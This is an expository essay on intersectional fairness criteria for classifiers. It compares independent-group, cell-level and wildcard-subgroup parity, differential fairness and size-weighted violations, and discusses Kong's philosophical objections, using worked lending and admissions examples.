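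The 80 points can be divided between `111` and `000` in many ways. Yang and colleagues' solution takes 40 from `111` and adds 40 to `000`. Taking all 80 from `111` lowers that cell's approval rate to 6.4% and leaves the others unchanged. The population's rate falls to 40%, each independent group has exactly that rate, and the error is still 10%, but the largest violation among the cells more than doubles. At the other extreme, the bank could approve everyone in `000` and 80.8% of `111`. A classifier can therefore have 10% error and satisfy independent-group fairness with any approval rate for `111` between 6.4% and 80.8%. The rate these applicants get may depend on an incidental detail of the training algorithm.

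Intersectional fairness requires one rate for all eight cells. Error is lowest when that rate is a median of the cells' repayment rates, and any value from 0.384 to 0.576 gives the same error of 0.148. That is 148 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, compared with 100 under independent-group fairness.

### When equal marginal rates are enough

All of these failures involve interactions between attributes. There are no interactions, in a broad sense, if each attribute makes its own contribution to a cell's total score and the cell's selection rate always rises with that total. The contributions might add percentage points to the rate, multiply it by a factor, or add up inside a logistic curve. Independent-group fairness then forces every occupied cell to have the same rate, even when the attributes are correlated.

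Marginal parity means that the average cell rate among people with any given value of an attribute is r. Each attribute's contribution therefore has zero covariance with the cell rate across the population, and so does the sum of the contributions. Because the cell rate always rises with this sum, their covariance can be zero only if the rate is the same for everybody.

The condition concerns the cells' approval rates, and the form of the model doesn't guarantee it. A logistic regression with no interaction terms can still produce interactions in the rates if it also uses income and low incomes are concentrated in one cell.

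Molina and Loiseau study how marginal disparities combine when a classifier misses parity. They measure the disparity between two groups as the absolute logarithm of the ratio of their rates, so 0 means equality, and they compare refusal rates as well as approval rates. An attribute's unfairness is the largest disparity between any two of its groups, and intersectional unfairness is the largest between any two cells. They prove that intersectional unfairness is at most the sum of the attributes' unfairness if the attributes are independent of one another, both in the whole population and among people who received the same prediction. Under the same conditions, intersectional unfairness equals the sum if only one outcome matters, such as approval.

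Adding logarithms means multiplying ratios, so modest disparities compound. Suppose the bank approves 50% of applicants with neither of two disadvantages, 40% of those with only one and 32% of those with both, and that the attributes are independent and evenly split. On each attribute separately, the ratio of approval rates is 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Between the worst-treated and best-treated cells, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A third attribute with the same effect would lower it to 0.512.

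For a yes/no classifier, the version that covers both outcomes allows at most one of the two attributes to be associated with the decision, so there are no separate disparities to combine. Suppose disability and minority religion are both rarer among approved applicants than among refused ones, and unrelated within each set. They are then correlated in the pooled population, which violates the requirement that they be independent there too. The version for approvals alone avoids this restriction because it requires independence only in the whole population and among the approved. The example with rates of 50%, 40% and 32% uses this version. Molina and Loiseau consider their conditions too strong to expect in practice.

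Independence between protected attributes in the population is not enough on its own to make fairness on each attribute carry over to their intersections. In their counterexample, two independent, evenly split attributes produce cells with selection rates of 25% and 75%, although every marginal rate is 50%. This is a milder form of the pattern that Kearns and colleagues describe. The same problem arises with the 1,000 loan applicants. A tenth have a disability, a tenth belong to the religious minority and a hundredth are in both groups, as independence predicts. Each group also makes up a tenth of the 500 approved applicants, but none of those approved is in both groups, where independence would predict five.

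For the general case, Molina and Loiseau prove bounds that hold for most comparisons instead of all. Draw a decision at random, then draw two people who received it, and compare the rates at which their cells receive that decision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute log ratio is no more than

(sum of the attributes' largest log ratios, for the worse outcome) + 2√2 · s\* / √δ

Here s\* measures the distance from the independence conditions. Each cell has a ratio of its actual share of the population to the share it would have if the attributes were independent, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of this ratio across people. σ_y is defined the same way, using shares among people who received the same decision. Then s\* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2), which is zero exactly when both conditions hold.

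The bound is loose. In the example with rates of 25% and 75%, the largest actual ratio between two cells' rates is 3. The marginal term and σ are both zero in this example, and s\* is about 0.48. With δ = 0.1, the value used in the paper's experiments, the bound allows a ratio of about 70. A second bound in the same theorem, which also uses the information that the attributes jointly carry about the decision, lowers this to about 15.

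Molina and Loiseau trained a random forest to predict poverty using 1990 US census data, with nearly 2.5 million records, and examined 12 sets of eight protected attributes. On average, the sum of marginal terms was reasonably close to the true intersectional unfairness, while the theorem's bounds were far above it. On the random distributions with ten attributes, the sum was close to zero and useless as an estimate. The sum works when disparities come mainly from the attributes' individual effects, but the marginal rates cannot show whether that condition holds.

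They also propose a compromise for data that are too thin to fill all the cells but sufficient for some combinations. The method starts with each attribute in its own block and repeatedly merges two blocks, choosing the merger that makes s\* smallest. Two blocks can merge only if every combination of values in the new block has examples of every outcome. The method then adds up the blocks' unfairness, treating each block as one attribute with many values. This sum includes interactions within blocks but still ignores those between them. As the data grow, the blocks merge into one and the estimate approaches the true intersectional unfairness. In the census experiments, grouping improved on the plain sum.

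### The dispute over the criterion's motivation

If independent-group fairness permits all this, it needs some other justification. In the meta-review NeurIPS published for Yang and colleagues' paper, the meta-reviewer found the definition poorly motivated "aside from computational considerations" and asked for stronger practical reasons. The meta-reviewer attributed this concern to all the reviewers, but none of the four expressed it in those terms in their individual reviews. The closest comments are one reviewer's question about the choice of group families, mentioned above, and another's request for more on what the general framework adds, which was repeated after the authors replied.

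In that reply, Yang and colleagues argue that the criterion arises naturally when someone requires fairness for each attribute independently. Most of their case, however, is computational. Their algorithm tracks one table of predictions and outcomes per independent group instead of one per cell, and its statistical error depends on a number of groups that grows linearly with M instead of exponentially. They also describe themselves as the first to analyse the criterion, but in the published paper they credit Celis and colleagues with an earlier algorithm for it that has guarantees on new data. The final version offers no new argument for the criterion. Its introduction defends it with one sentence, already in the June 2020 preprint, which says that it "still provides a broad measure of fairness and is much easier to enforce".

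The computational argument has some merit. With 18 binary attributes, a bank can estimate the 36 marginal rates from a few thousand records, while most of the 262,144 intersectional cells would be empty. But the argument concerns what the bank can measure, so an applicant in a badly treated cell has little reason to accept it as an account of fairness.

The three-attribute example suggests accuracy as a second motivation for the weaker criterion, which avoids 48 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. But in Yang and colleagues' solution, all the remaining errors fall on two of the eight cells. In `111`, the bank refuses 40 of every 100 applicants even though they would repay, and in `000` it lends to 40 of every 100 who will default. A bank that chose the criterion for its accuracy would have to explain to the applicants in `111` why so many of the errors fall on them.

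## What intersectional-group fairness guarantees

A classifier satisfies intersectional-group fairness when every cell has the population's selection rate. With a tolerance, each cell's rate must lie within ν of r. An auditor who applies this test to sex, race and age calculates eight rates, none of which is the rate for women. The auditor doesn't need that one. If all the cells are within ν, so are women, Black women, people over 60 and every other union of cells. (Empty cells have no rate and drop out of the argument.)

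### Why the cells control larger groups

Let g be a group made up of several cells, and let w(c) be the share of g's members who belong to cell c. These weights are never negative and add up to 1. The group's selection rate is the weighted average of its cells' rates:

r(g) = Σ w(c) × r(c)

Subtracting r from both sides gives r(g) − r = Σ w(c) × (r(c) − r). Each difference in brackets lies between −ν and ν, so their weighted average does too, which means |r(g) − r| ≤ ν.

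Suppose a bank approves 450 of 1,000 applicants and the tolerance is 5 percentage points:

| | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 of 100 (40%) | 141 of 300 (47%) | 181 of 400 (45.3%) |
| Men | 50 of 100 (50%) | 219 of 500 (43.8%) | 269 of 600 (44.8%) |
| All | 90 of 200 (45%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

Two cells are at the limit of the tolerance, but no independent group's rate is more than 0.3 points from the population's. The argument also covers groups that no wildcard pattern describes, as long as membership depends only on the protected attributes. For example, applicants who are women or Black have a rate of 231 in 500, or 46.2%. Low earners are not a union of cells, so the argument doesn't limit how far the bank's rate for them can be from the population's.

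A group's violation is exactly ν if all its cells deviate by ν in the same direction. The limit is tighter for a group that makes up more than half the population. Its surplus and the surplus of everyone outside it sum to zero, so if its share of the population is p, its violation is at most ν(1 − p)/p. White applicants make up 80% of this population, so their rate must be within 1.25 points of 45%.

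### The general statement

Yang and colleagues prove this result for a broad class of fairness measures in Proposition 3.2. They summarize a classifier's results in confusion matrices, C for the population and Cᵍ for group g, and measure unfairness to the group with a function φ(C, Cᵍ). The group passes if φ ≤ 0. For demographic parity, φ = |r(g) − r| − ν.

A group's confusion matrix is the average of its cells' matrices, with the same weights w(c) as before. The proof needs φ to be quasiconvex in its second argument, which means that its value at an average of several matrices is never greater than the largest of its values at those matrices. Then

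φ(C, Cᵍ) ≤ the largest φ(C, Cᶜ) among the cells c in g ≤ 0

and the group passes because its cells do. The converse fails, as the classifier that approves only Black men and white women shows.

The published statements of the proposition contain errors. The June 2020 preprint gives the right condition, quasiconvexity, but omits the premise that the cells pass. The supplement to the conference version includes the premise but uses the word "quasiconcave", which its proof defines by the inequality for quasiconvex functions. Both versions also restrict φ to non-negative values, which would rule out any tolerance, but the proof doesn't use this restriction.

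Quasiconcavity, the opposite condition, would not be enough. For example, the measure r(g)(1 − r(g)) is quasiconcave. It is zero when everyone in a group gets the same decision and 0.25 when half are approved. If a bank approves all white women and refuses all Black women, both cells score zero, but women as a whole score 0.25 if the cells are the same size.

### Statistics that average over cells

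The proposition applies to most of the rates that fairness criteria use, but the weights differ:

| Statistic for group g | Weight of a cell |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | its share of g's members |
| Error rate | its share of g's members |
| True-positive rate | its share of g's members with Y = 1 |
| False-positive rate | its share of g's members with Y = 0 |
| Precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) | its share of g's approved members |

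*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) gives the corresponding whole-population weights for every statistic here except precision.

The true-positive rate for a group is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by the number of people in each subgroup who would repay. Suppose 20 of 100 Black women and 180 of 300 white women would repay, and the true-positive rates are 80% and 60%. The bank approves 16 + 108 = 124 of the 200 women who would repay, so the rate for women is 62%. Weighting by headcount would incorrectly give 65%.

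The true-positive rate is a ratio of entries, or sums of entries, in the confusion matrix, so it isn't linear in that matrix. The proposition still applies because the rate for a combined group always lies between the smallest and largest rates of its parts, which is all quasiconvexity requires. So if equal opportunity holds within ν in every cell, it also holds within ν in every union of cells. The same is true of equalized odds, because the argument applies to both the true-positive and false-positive rates.

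### A statistic that does not: AUC

Many lenders score each applicant first and choose a cut-off later. A common measure of a score's quality is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who would repay scores higher than a randomly chosen applicant who would default, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and one no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

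Suppose Black women who would repay score 40 and those who would default score 30, while white women score 80 and 70 respectively. The AUC is 1 in each cell. When the two cells are pooled, with all four kinds of women equally common, a quarter of the comparisons pair a Black woman who would repay (40) with a white woman who would default (70), and the score ranks these pairs wrongly. The AUC for women is therefore 0.75, although any weighted average of the two cells' AUCs would be 1.

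To refute the implication itself, the cells must also match the population. The following example does this with a score that depends only on race:

| | Score | Would repay | Would default | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 30 | 25 | 75 | 0.5 |
| White women | 70 | 75 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Black men | 30 | 75 | 25 | 0.5 |
| White men | 70 | 25 | 75 | 0.5 |

Everyone in a cell has the same score, so each cell's AUC is 0.5. The population's AUC is also 0.5, because half of those who would repay and half of those who would default have the higher score, so every cell has a violation of zero. But among women, white applicants have the higher score and usually repay, so the AUC is 0.75. Among men, the applicants with the higher score usually default, so the AUC is 0.25.

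Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, express the AUC of a combined population as a weighted average of comparisons within and between groups. A union of k cells has k within-cell comparisons and k(k − 1) between-cell comparisons, and the between-cell results can't be inferred from the cells' own AUCs. In heart-disease data from the Framingham study, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.768 within each sex, but the chance that a man with the disease outranked a woman without it was 0.795, compared with 0.737 for a woman with the disease and a man without it. An audit of ranking therefore has to include comparisons between groups.

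### Comparing rates by ratio

A fixed tolerance in percentage points allows larger relative differences when approvals are rare. With a population rate of 45% and a tolerance of 5 points, cell rates can range from 40% to 50%, a ratio of 0.8. With a population rate of 10%, the same tolerance allows rates from 5% to 15%, so one cell's members could be three times as likely to be approved as another's.

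Differential fairness, the criterion that James Foulds and colleagues propose in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, limits ratios instead. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every two occupied cells c and c′ and for each decision y,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(h = y | c) / P(h = y | c′) ≤ e^ε

If the bank is unsure about the distribution of its applicants, the inequality has to hold for every distribution the bank considers plausible. An ε of 0 means equal rates, and the four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = 0.223. Foulds and colleagues adapted the definition from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what published results reveal about individuals. When ε is small, an outsider learns little from the decision about which cell the applicant belongs to.

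The inequality applies to refusals as well as approvals. Approval rates of 98% and 96% have a ratio close to 1, but the corresponding refusal rates are 2% and 4%, so ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.69.

If a classifier is ε-differentially fair for all the attributes together, it is also ε-differentially fair for any selection of them. The paper calls this the intersectionality property. The proof restates the definition as a requirement that, for each decision, the logarithm of the highest cell rate minus the logarithm of the lowest be at most ε. Dropping an attribute merges cells, and a merged group's rate is an average of its cells' rates. The highest group rate therefore can't exceed the highest cell rate, and the lowest can't fall below the lowest cell rate, so the gap between the logarithms can't grow.

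Foulds and colleagues present this implication from cells to larger groups as an advantage over the criterion of Kearns and colleagues, for which an auditor has to list the larger groups separately. The implication fails when small cells count for less, so the advantage comes from leaving out the size weights. Like differential fairness, a plain tolerance ν on every cell also carries over to the larger groups.

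### The admissions example

The paper illustrates the property with invented university admissions, using numbers adapted from a well-known study of kidney-stone treatments:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

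Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, by 6.4 and 4.3 points, but gender B has the higher rate overall, by 4.6 points. This is Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because three quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates, while about three quarters of gender B's belong to race 1.

Aggregation has reversed the order of the genders, but it hasn't increased the disparity beyond the largest one between cells. For gender and race together, ε is 1.511, which comes from refusal rates of 31.3% for gender B in race 2 and 6.9% for gender A in race 1, a ratio of 4.5. For race alone, ε is 0.867, and for gender alone it is 0.233. The bound therefore limits the disparity between larger groups but doesn't indicate which group fares better.

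On admission rates alone, the university would pass a four-fifths test for gender (a ratio of 0.94) and for race (0.82). It would fail the test across combined gender-and-race groups, where the ratio of the lowest admission rate to the highest is 0.74.

The paper defines a version of differential fairness that applies within each department. A bound of ε in every department doesn't generally carry over to the university as a whole, although the paper states as a theorem that it does. Suppose one department admits 80% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of gender, so that ε is 0 in both. If 90% of men but only 10% of women apply to the first, the university admits 74% of men and 26% of women. The bound carries over if all groups apply to the departments in the same proportions. Cells don't need this condition because the inequality already compares every cell with every other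 one, whereas the departmental version never compares applicants to different departments.

### What equal cell rates leave open

A cell's rate is an average, so it can hide differences within the cell, just as *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* describes for broad groups. Hardt and colleagues' objection that a classifier can select carefully in one group and randomly in another also applies to cells.

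Attributes missing from the list have no protection either. Suppose a tenth of the applicants in each cell of race and sex have a disability, and the bank refuses all of them and approves half of everyone else. Each of the four cells then has an approval rate of 45%. Adding disability as a third attribute produces eight cells, four with a rate of 0% and four with a rate of 50%, and the largest violation rises from zero to 45 points. Adding an attribute can never lower the largest violation, because each old cell is a union of new ones.

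Equal approval rates can be low, and a bank that refuses everybody has perfect parity. A bank that also tries to be accurate may still equalize at a low rate. In the earlier lending example with three attributes, approving 38.4% of every cell is as accurate as approving 57.6%, and the criterion allows either, though the first yields 384 loans per 1,000 applicants and the second 576. Compared with approving exactly those who would repay, the 38.4% rate raises approvals in only one of the eight cells and lowers them in four.

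Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a metric should not reward predictions the user knows to be wrong, as demographic parity can. They suggest replacing equality with sufficiency, which would require, for instance, that the classifier's accuracy reach some level c in every group. Lowering accuracy for one group then never improves the result. If every cell meets this minimum, so does any larger group made up of those cells, because its accuracy is an average of theirs. But the minimum still permits large gaps between groups. With c = 70%, a classifier could be 71% accurate for Black women and 99% accurate for white men.

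### Attributes and oppressions

The philosopher Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, rejects the view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic is roughly equal across all combinations of the protected attributes. Kong's objection applies to every criterion discussed so far that requires equality across cells.

One objection starts from the Black feminist writing that introduced the idea of intersectionality, which is about how racism, sexism and poverty work together. On this account, Black women are oppressed because of how a racist and sexist society treats people with their attributes, not because they have two attributes. A parity criterion refers only to the attributes and would work the same way for handedness and month of birth. Kong infers that dividing people into finer groups doesn't address the intersection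 of oppressions and draws attention away from it.

Kong's main example is face recognition, where Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of Black women and fewer than 1% of white men. Kong traces the gap to image collections with few Black women, to the underpaid crowdworkers who assemble them and to companies that employ few Black women as developers. Equalising the error rates would not change any of these conditions.

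A defender of parity can reply that the evidence in this example comes from comparing cells. Nobody could have looked for the causes of the disparity without first measuring it, and Kong accepts that parity among subgroups is "a step forward". Measuring combinations can also correct a theory of how oppressions combine. Gasdaglis and Madva discuss an experiment in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* in which people proposed starting salaries for fictitious job applicants. Participants offered less to a straight Black man and to a gay white man than to a straight white man, but not to a gay Black man. Adding a penalty for race to a penalty for sexuality would have wrongly predicted that the gay Black man would receive the lowest offer.

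Some justifications for parity criteria also refer to oppression. Foulds and colleagues assume that people's potential does not differ substantially between groups and that differences in measured merit are largely due to structural disadvantage. On that assumption, equal outcomes correct for the disadvantage. If this is right, Kong is wrong to treat the criterion as only about attributes. But the justification depends mostly on the assumption, which the classifier's data cannot confirm.

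Kong's objection is more convincing as a point about diagnosing the cause of a disparity. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) distinguishes cumulative discrimination, in which separate disadvantages add up, from intersectional discrimination, in which they cannot be separated. A minimum height for a job excludes more women than men and more people of some nationalities than others, so women of those nationalities are affected twice. A ban on headscarves affects Muslim women specifically. Either rule could produce the same low selection rate in one cell. Comparing all the cells may show whether the effects add up, but it won't identify the rule responsible.

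### Endless splitting or an arbitrary stop

Kong's next argument is a dilemma, which runs as follows:

1. A parity criterion needs a list of attributes, and the characteristics that might affect a prediction have no natural end. A hiring algorithm trained on a company's past employees might favour Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees over Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees.
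2. The criterion must cover either every combination of such characteristics or a selection.
3. If it covers every combination, the groups shrink until each contains one person. Thirty binary attributes already give more than a billion cells. Parity between individuals is no longer a measure aimed at racism or sexism.
4. If it covers a selection, somebody has to choose, and any choice is open to the charge of being arbitrary. Choosing the groups that are large enough to measure would exclude people whose numbers are small because of oppression.
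5. Looking for unfairness only in a few arbitrarily chosen groups is what allows fairness gerrymandering. The criterion therefore either loses its purpose or brings back the problem it was meant to solve.

The claim about individuals is correct for demographic parity. When each cell contains one person, a deterministic classifier gives every cell a rate of 0 or 1, so parity requires it to approve everyone or refuse everyone. Equal opportunity has a more reasonable limit, in which everyone who would repay has the same chance of a loan. But nobody can verify this, because an estimate from a single person can only be 0 or 1, as Himmelreich and colleagues point out about accuracy.

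Most replies therefore defend a selection. One option is to take the list of attributes from the law. Roy and colleagues explain that European Union law on discrimination between private parties has a closed list of grounds: racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The number of cells is then finite, but it may still be large. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 for a European audit with three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Kong anticipates this reply and objects that the law omits some attributes that need protection and recognised others, such as sexual orientation, only recently. That is a good reason to revise the list, but it doesn't show that the list is arbitrary. A bigger difficulty is that a list of grounds doesn't specify whether combinations of them are also protected. According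 to Roy and colleagues, the European Court of Justice has resisted treating intersectional discrimination as a separate type, while a Spanish law of 2022 covers it explicitly.

Another reply to the regress is to stop expecting a final list. Gasdaglis and Madva argue that the regress affects any version of intersectionality that makes a general claim about how social categories combine. They find this worry in the *DeGraffenreid* ruling, where the court feared that protecting Black women as a class would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box" of further combinations. They propose treating intersectionality as a regulative ideal, a principle that guides inquiry. On their view, investigators should act as if any category might depend on others, and use evidence to decide which divisions matter in a given case.

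The averaging argument makes this reply more attractive for classifiers than it might be elsewhere. An auditor who adds visa status to race and sex doesn't have to give up the earlier groups, because a classifier that passes the finer test at tolerance ν also passes the coarser one. The auditor can therefore begin with attributes for which there is evidence of discrimination and add others later. But passing an audit shows only that a classifier is fair with respect to the attributes examined so far. There may also be too little data to divide the groups further. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) addresses this problem by taking group size and uncertainty into account when measuring fairness.

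Neither reply helps if the data lack the relevant category. Kong cites an airport body scanner whose operator has to select "male" or "female", so a nonbinary traveller may trigger an alarm under either setting. An auditor can't compare false-alarm rates for nonbinary people if the system doesn't record which travellers are nonbinary. Adding more attributes doesn't solve this, because the problem is the permitted values of an attribute already on the list. Kong's *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory* argues that critics who accuse intersectional theory of fragmenting women wrongly assume that identities are fixed. Applying a parity criterion requires that assumption, at least while calculating rates, so the criterion is more exposed to the regress than the theory it draws on.

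### Equal rates and fair shares

Finally, Kong argues that equal rates are not always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and the programme admits a third of each group, or ten white men and one Black woman. Kong argues that this reproduces the existing underrepresentation of Black women, who had earned only about 40 philosophy doctorates in the United States, according to a 2016 estimate. The programme might do better to admit two or all three of the Black women.

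Kong's factual premise follows from the definition of demographic parity. A group has the population's selection rate exactly when its share of those selected equals its share of the applicants. Parity in every cell therefore preserves the composition of the applicant pool, including any imbalance due to past discrimination. If the programme admitted all three Black women and ten white men, the overall rate would be 39% and the Black women's rate 100%, a violation of 61 percentage points. This is severe unfairness under the criterion because the absolute difference is the same whether a group is favoured or disadvantaged.

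Allowing for Kong's example takes more than dropping the upper limit. If no cell may fall below the population's rate, with no tolerance, then none can be above it either, because the population's rate is the average of the cells' rates. The requirement has to apply only to selected cells, or the minimum has to be a fixed number. For example, a minimum admission rate of 33% for every cell would allow the programme to admit all three Black women, and it would guarantee the same minimum for every larger group.

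Kong has a further objection, which applies whichever rates are compared. Following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, Kong holds that justice is primarily the elimination of oppression, and that a theory about distributing goods overlooks the institutions that produce the distribution. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, finds that most research on fair machine learning implicitly appeals to equal distribution. Some harms involve no distribution. When a search for "black girls" returned mostly pornography, for example, there were no applicants whose selection rates could be compared.

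Himmelreich and colleagues accept that a commitment to fairness probably requires more than estimating the properties of models. This concedes a good deal to Kong, but still allows parity as one test among several. A parity test takes the decision and its consequences as given. Kong asks whether courts should use predictions of reoffending to lengthen sentences or to direct people towards help with poverty and addiction, and the same predictions, with equal rates in every cell, could be used for either purpose.

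## What wildcard-subgroup fairness adds

A classifier satisfies wildcard-subgroup fairness when the selection rate of every pattern lies within ν of the population's. There are many more patterns than cells. In a published review, a NeurIPS reviewer compared the two families and asked about the wildcard one, "isn't it immediate that the latter is redundant?"

As Yang and colleagues define the criterion, a classifier meets it on every wildcard subgroup if and only if it meets it on every cell. If every cell is within ν, the averaging argument shows that every union of cells is too, and every wildcard subgroup is a union of cells. Conversely, each cell is itself a wildcard subgroup, so a classifier that passes on all wildcard subgroups passes on all cells. Yang and colleagues make only this second point in a remark that confused another reviewer.

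A bigger group therefore can't have a larger violation than the worst cell, so the largest violation among the wildcard subgroups always equals the largest among the cells. An auditor who knows every cell's rate gains only a shorter description of the problem from the other patterns, such as "women over 60 are eight points low", which is easier to act on than a list of cells.

The equivalence holds when violations are unweighted and the auditor checks every occupied cell. Researchers often drop one or both conditions because small cells are hard to measure. The wildcard criterion can then detect unfairness that checking the cells would miss.

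### Rates average, but surpluses add up

Kearns and colleagues multiply each violation by the group's share of the population, P(g), and require

P(g) × |r(g) − r| ≤ γ

for every group g in the chosen class. In a data set of n people, the left side is the size of the group's surplus divided by n. In the first loan example, the women's surplus of −36 gives a size-weighted violation of 36/1,000 = 0.036, and so does the men's surplus of 36. A group and everyone outside it always have the same size-weighted violation.

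When cells merge into a larger group, their rates average but their surpluses add up. Suppose g consists of k cells and each satisfies the criterion at γ. Each cell's surplus then lies between −γn and γn, so the surplus of g lies between −kγn and kγn, and

P(g) × |r(g) − r| ≤ kγ

A group's size-weighted violation reaches kγ if all k of its cells are at the limit γ in the same direction. An independent group contains 2^(M−1) cells, so with eight binary attributes its violation can be 128 times the limit for a single cell. An auditor who checked only the cells would have to hold each one to γ/128 to guarantee γ for every wildcard subgroup.

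Kim and colleagues give a small example with two attributes and ten people in each cell:

| Group | Approved | Rate | Violation | Size-weighted violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `00` | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| `01` | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| `10` | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| `11` | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| `0*` | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| `1*` | 2 of 20 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
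| `*0` | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| `*1` | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.1, the classifier passes on every cell but fails on the first attribute. Kim and colleagues use this example to argue that fairness to the cells does not imply fairness on each attribute. They report 0.1 for the cells and 0.4 for the first attribute, because they take the largest score among the cells but add the scores of the attribute's two values. Adding the scores of the four cells would also give 0.4.

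The weights cause this failure. Without them, the violation is 0.4 for every cell and for both values of the first attribute, so the classifier fails at both levels whenever ν is below 0.4. The classifier is unfair at the cell level, since two cells have a rate of 90% and two have a rate of 10%. The cells' weighted scores are low only because each cell is a quarter of the population.

A more extreme case comes from clustering, where fairness requires each group to be spread across the clusters in the same proportions as the population. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 256 people, one in each cell of eight binary attributes. Everyone with a 0 for the first attribute goes into one cluster and everyone else goes into the other. Each cell scores 1/256, but the group with a 0 for the first attribute scores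 1/2, which is 128 times as much. (The measure adds the deviations in both clusters, so the scores are double those of a yes/no classifier.) As the number of attributes grows, with one person still in each cell, each cell's score approaches zero while the first attribute's score stays at 1/2.

If an auditor applies size weights to the cells alone, recording an irrelevant attribute can turn a failure into a pass, because the new attribute splits each cell and divides its surplus. The wildcard family prevents this because it keeps every old group, with an asterisk for the new attribute, so its largest size-weighted violation can never fall when the auditor adds an attribute.

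The effect also appears in real data, though it is much smaller. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* reports size-weighted violations in the COMPAS data, which concern a system for predicting reoffending. The violation was 0.0656 for gender alone and 0.0604 for the combinations of race and gender. In the Adult data, from the 1994 US census, it was 0.0434 for gender alone and 0.0431 for gender combined with nationality.

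### When small cells drop out of the check

Wildcard subgroups also matter when an auditor ignores cells below some minimum size. Kim and colleagues do this because parity for a tiny cell in the training data is weak evidence of parity in the population. In their Communities and Crime data, the 1,994 communities occupy 1,180 cells, and a minimum of 1% of the records would exclude all but five of them.

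The averaging argument then no longer covers every larger group. If a share d of a group's members are in cells that the auditor ignores, and the group's other cells are within ν, its violation can be as large as

(1 − d) × ν + d × max(r, 1 − r)

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the protected attributes are sex, age (over 60 or not) and national origin. Of these applicants, 800 share one origin, with 200 in each combination of sex and age. The other 200 come from ten less common origins, each with five people in every combination of sex and age. In the largest origin group, the bank approves half of the applicants in each combination of sex and age. Among applicants from the less common origins, it refuses all the women over 60 and all the younger men, and it approves all the younger women and all the men over 60.

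An auditor who ignores groups of fewer than 30 people would find these rates:

| Group | Selection rate |
|---|---|
| Women; men; people over 60; younger people; the majority origin | 50% |
| Each of the four majority-origin cells | 50% |
| Majority-origin applicants, by sex or by age | 50% |
| Women over 60; younger men | 40% |
| Men over 60; younger women | 60% |

The independent groups and the remaining cells all have perfect parity. The violation appears only in the patterns that fix sex and age and leave origin open. A fifth of the women over 60 are in ignored cells, so the formula allows a violation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 points at ν = 0, which is exactly what occurs. The auditor can also see who is affected. Of the 250 women over 60, the 200 in the majority-origin cell received all 100 approvals, and the other 50 received none.

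For this reason, Kim and colleagues keep the groups defined by one or two attributes on their list even when they drop small cells. They add that a classifier fair to most cells but unfair to, say, all women would be hard to justify socially. When they trained classifiers without the one-attribute groups, parity on single attributes could get worse even where the cells did well. Leaving out the two-attribute groups slightly worsened parity for those groups in the Adult data. Their scores were weighted by group size and their method also dropped small cells, so these tests don't show how much each practice contributed.

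### What a size weight permits

A group that makes up a share p of the population may deviate by γ/p. At γ = 0.005, the limits are:

| Group's share of the population | Largest violation allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 5% | 10 points |
| 1% | 50 points |

The last row applies to the bank that refused all ten applicants in its smallest cell. They make up 1% of the total, so their size-weighted violation is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the bank passes. It could refuse everyone in any group of ten or fewer and still pass.

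*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that dividing a group's size-weighted violation by r(1 − r) gives the difference between the group's share of the approved applicants and its share of the refused ones. The ten applicants are 0% of the approved and 2% of the refused, which matches 0.005/0.25 = 0.02. The weighted measure therefore compares the makeup of the approved and refused groups, and ten applicants can't change either much. This comparison may be what a regulator needs to assess the bank's decisions as a whole, but it doesn't describe the ten applicants' chance of a loan, which was zero.

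Foulds and colleagues object that weighting by group size discounts minorities, who are often most exposed to discrimination. They illustrate this with a majority whose members have an 80% chance of the positive prediction and a minority whose members have a 10% chance. If the minority is half of the population, its size-weighted violation is 0.175. If it is 1%, the violation falls to 0.007, although the majority's chance is still eight times the minority's.

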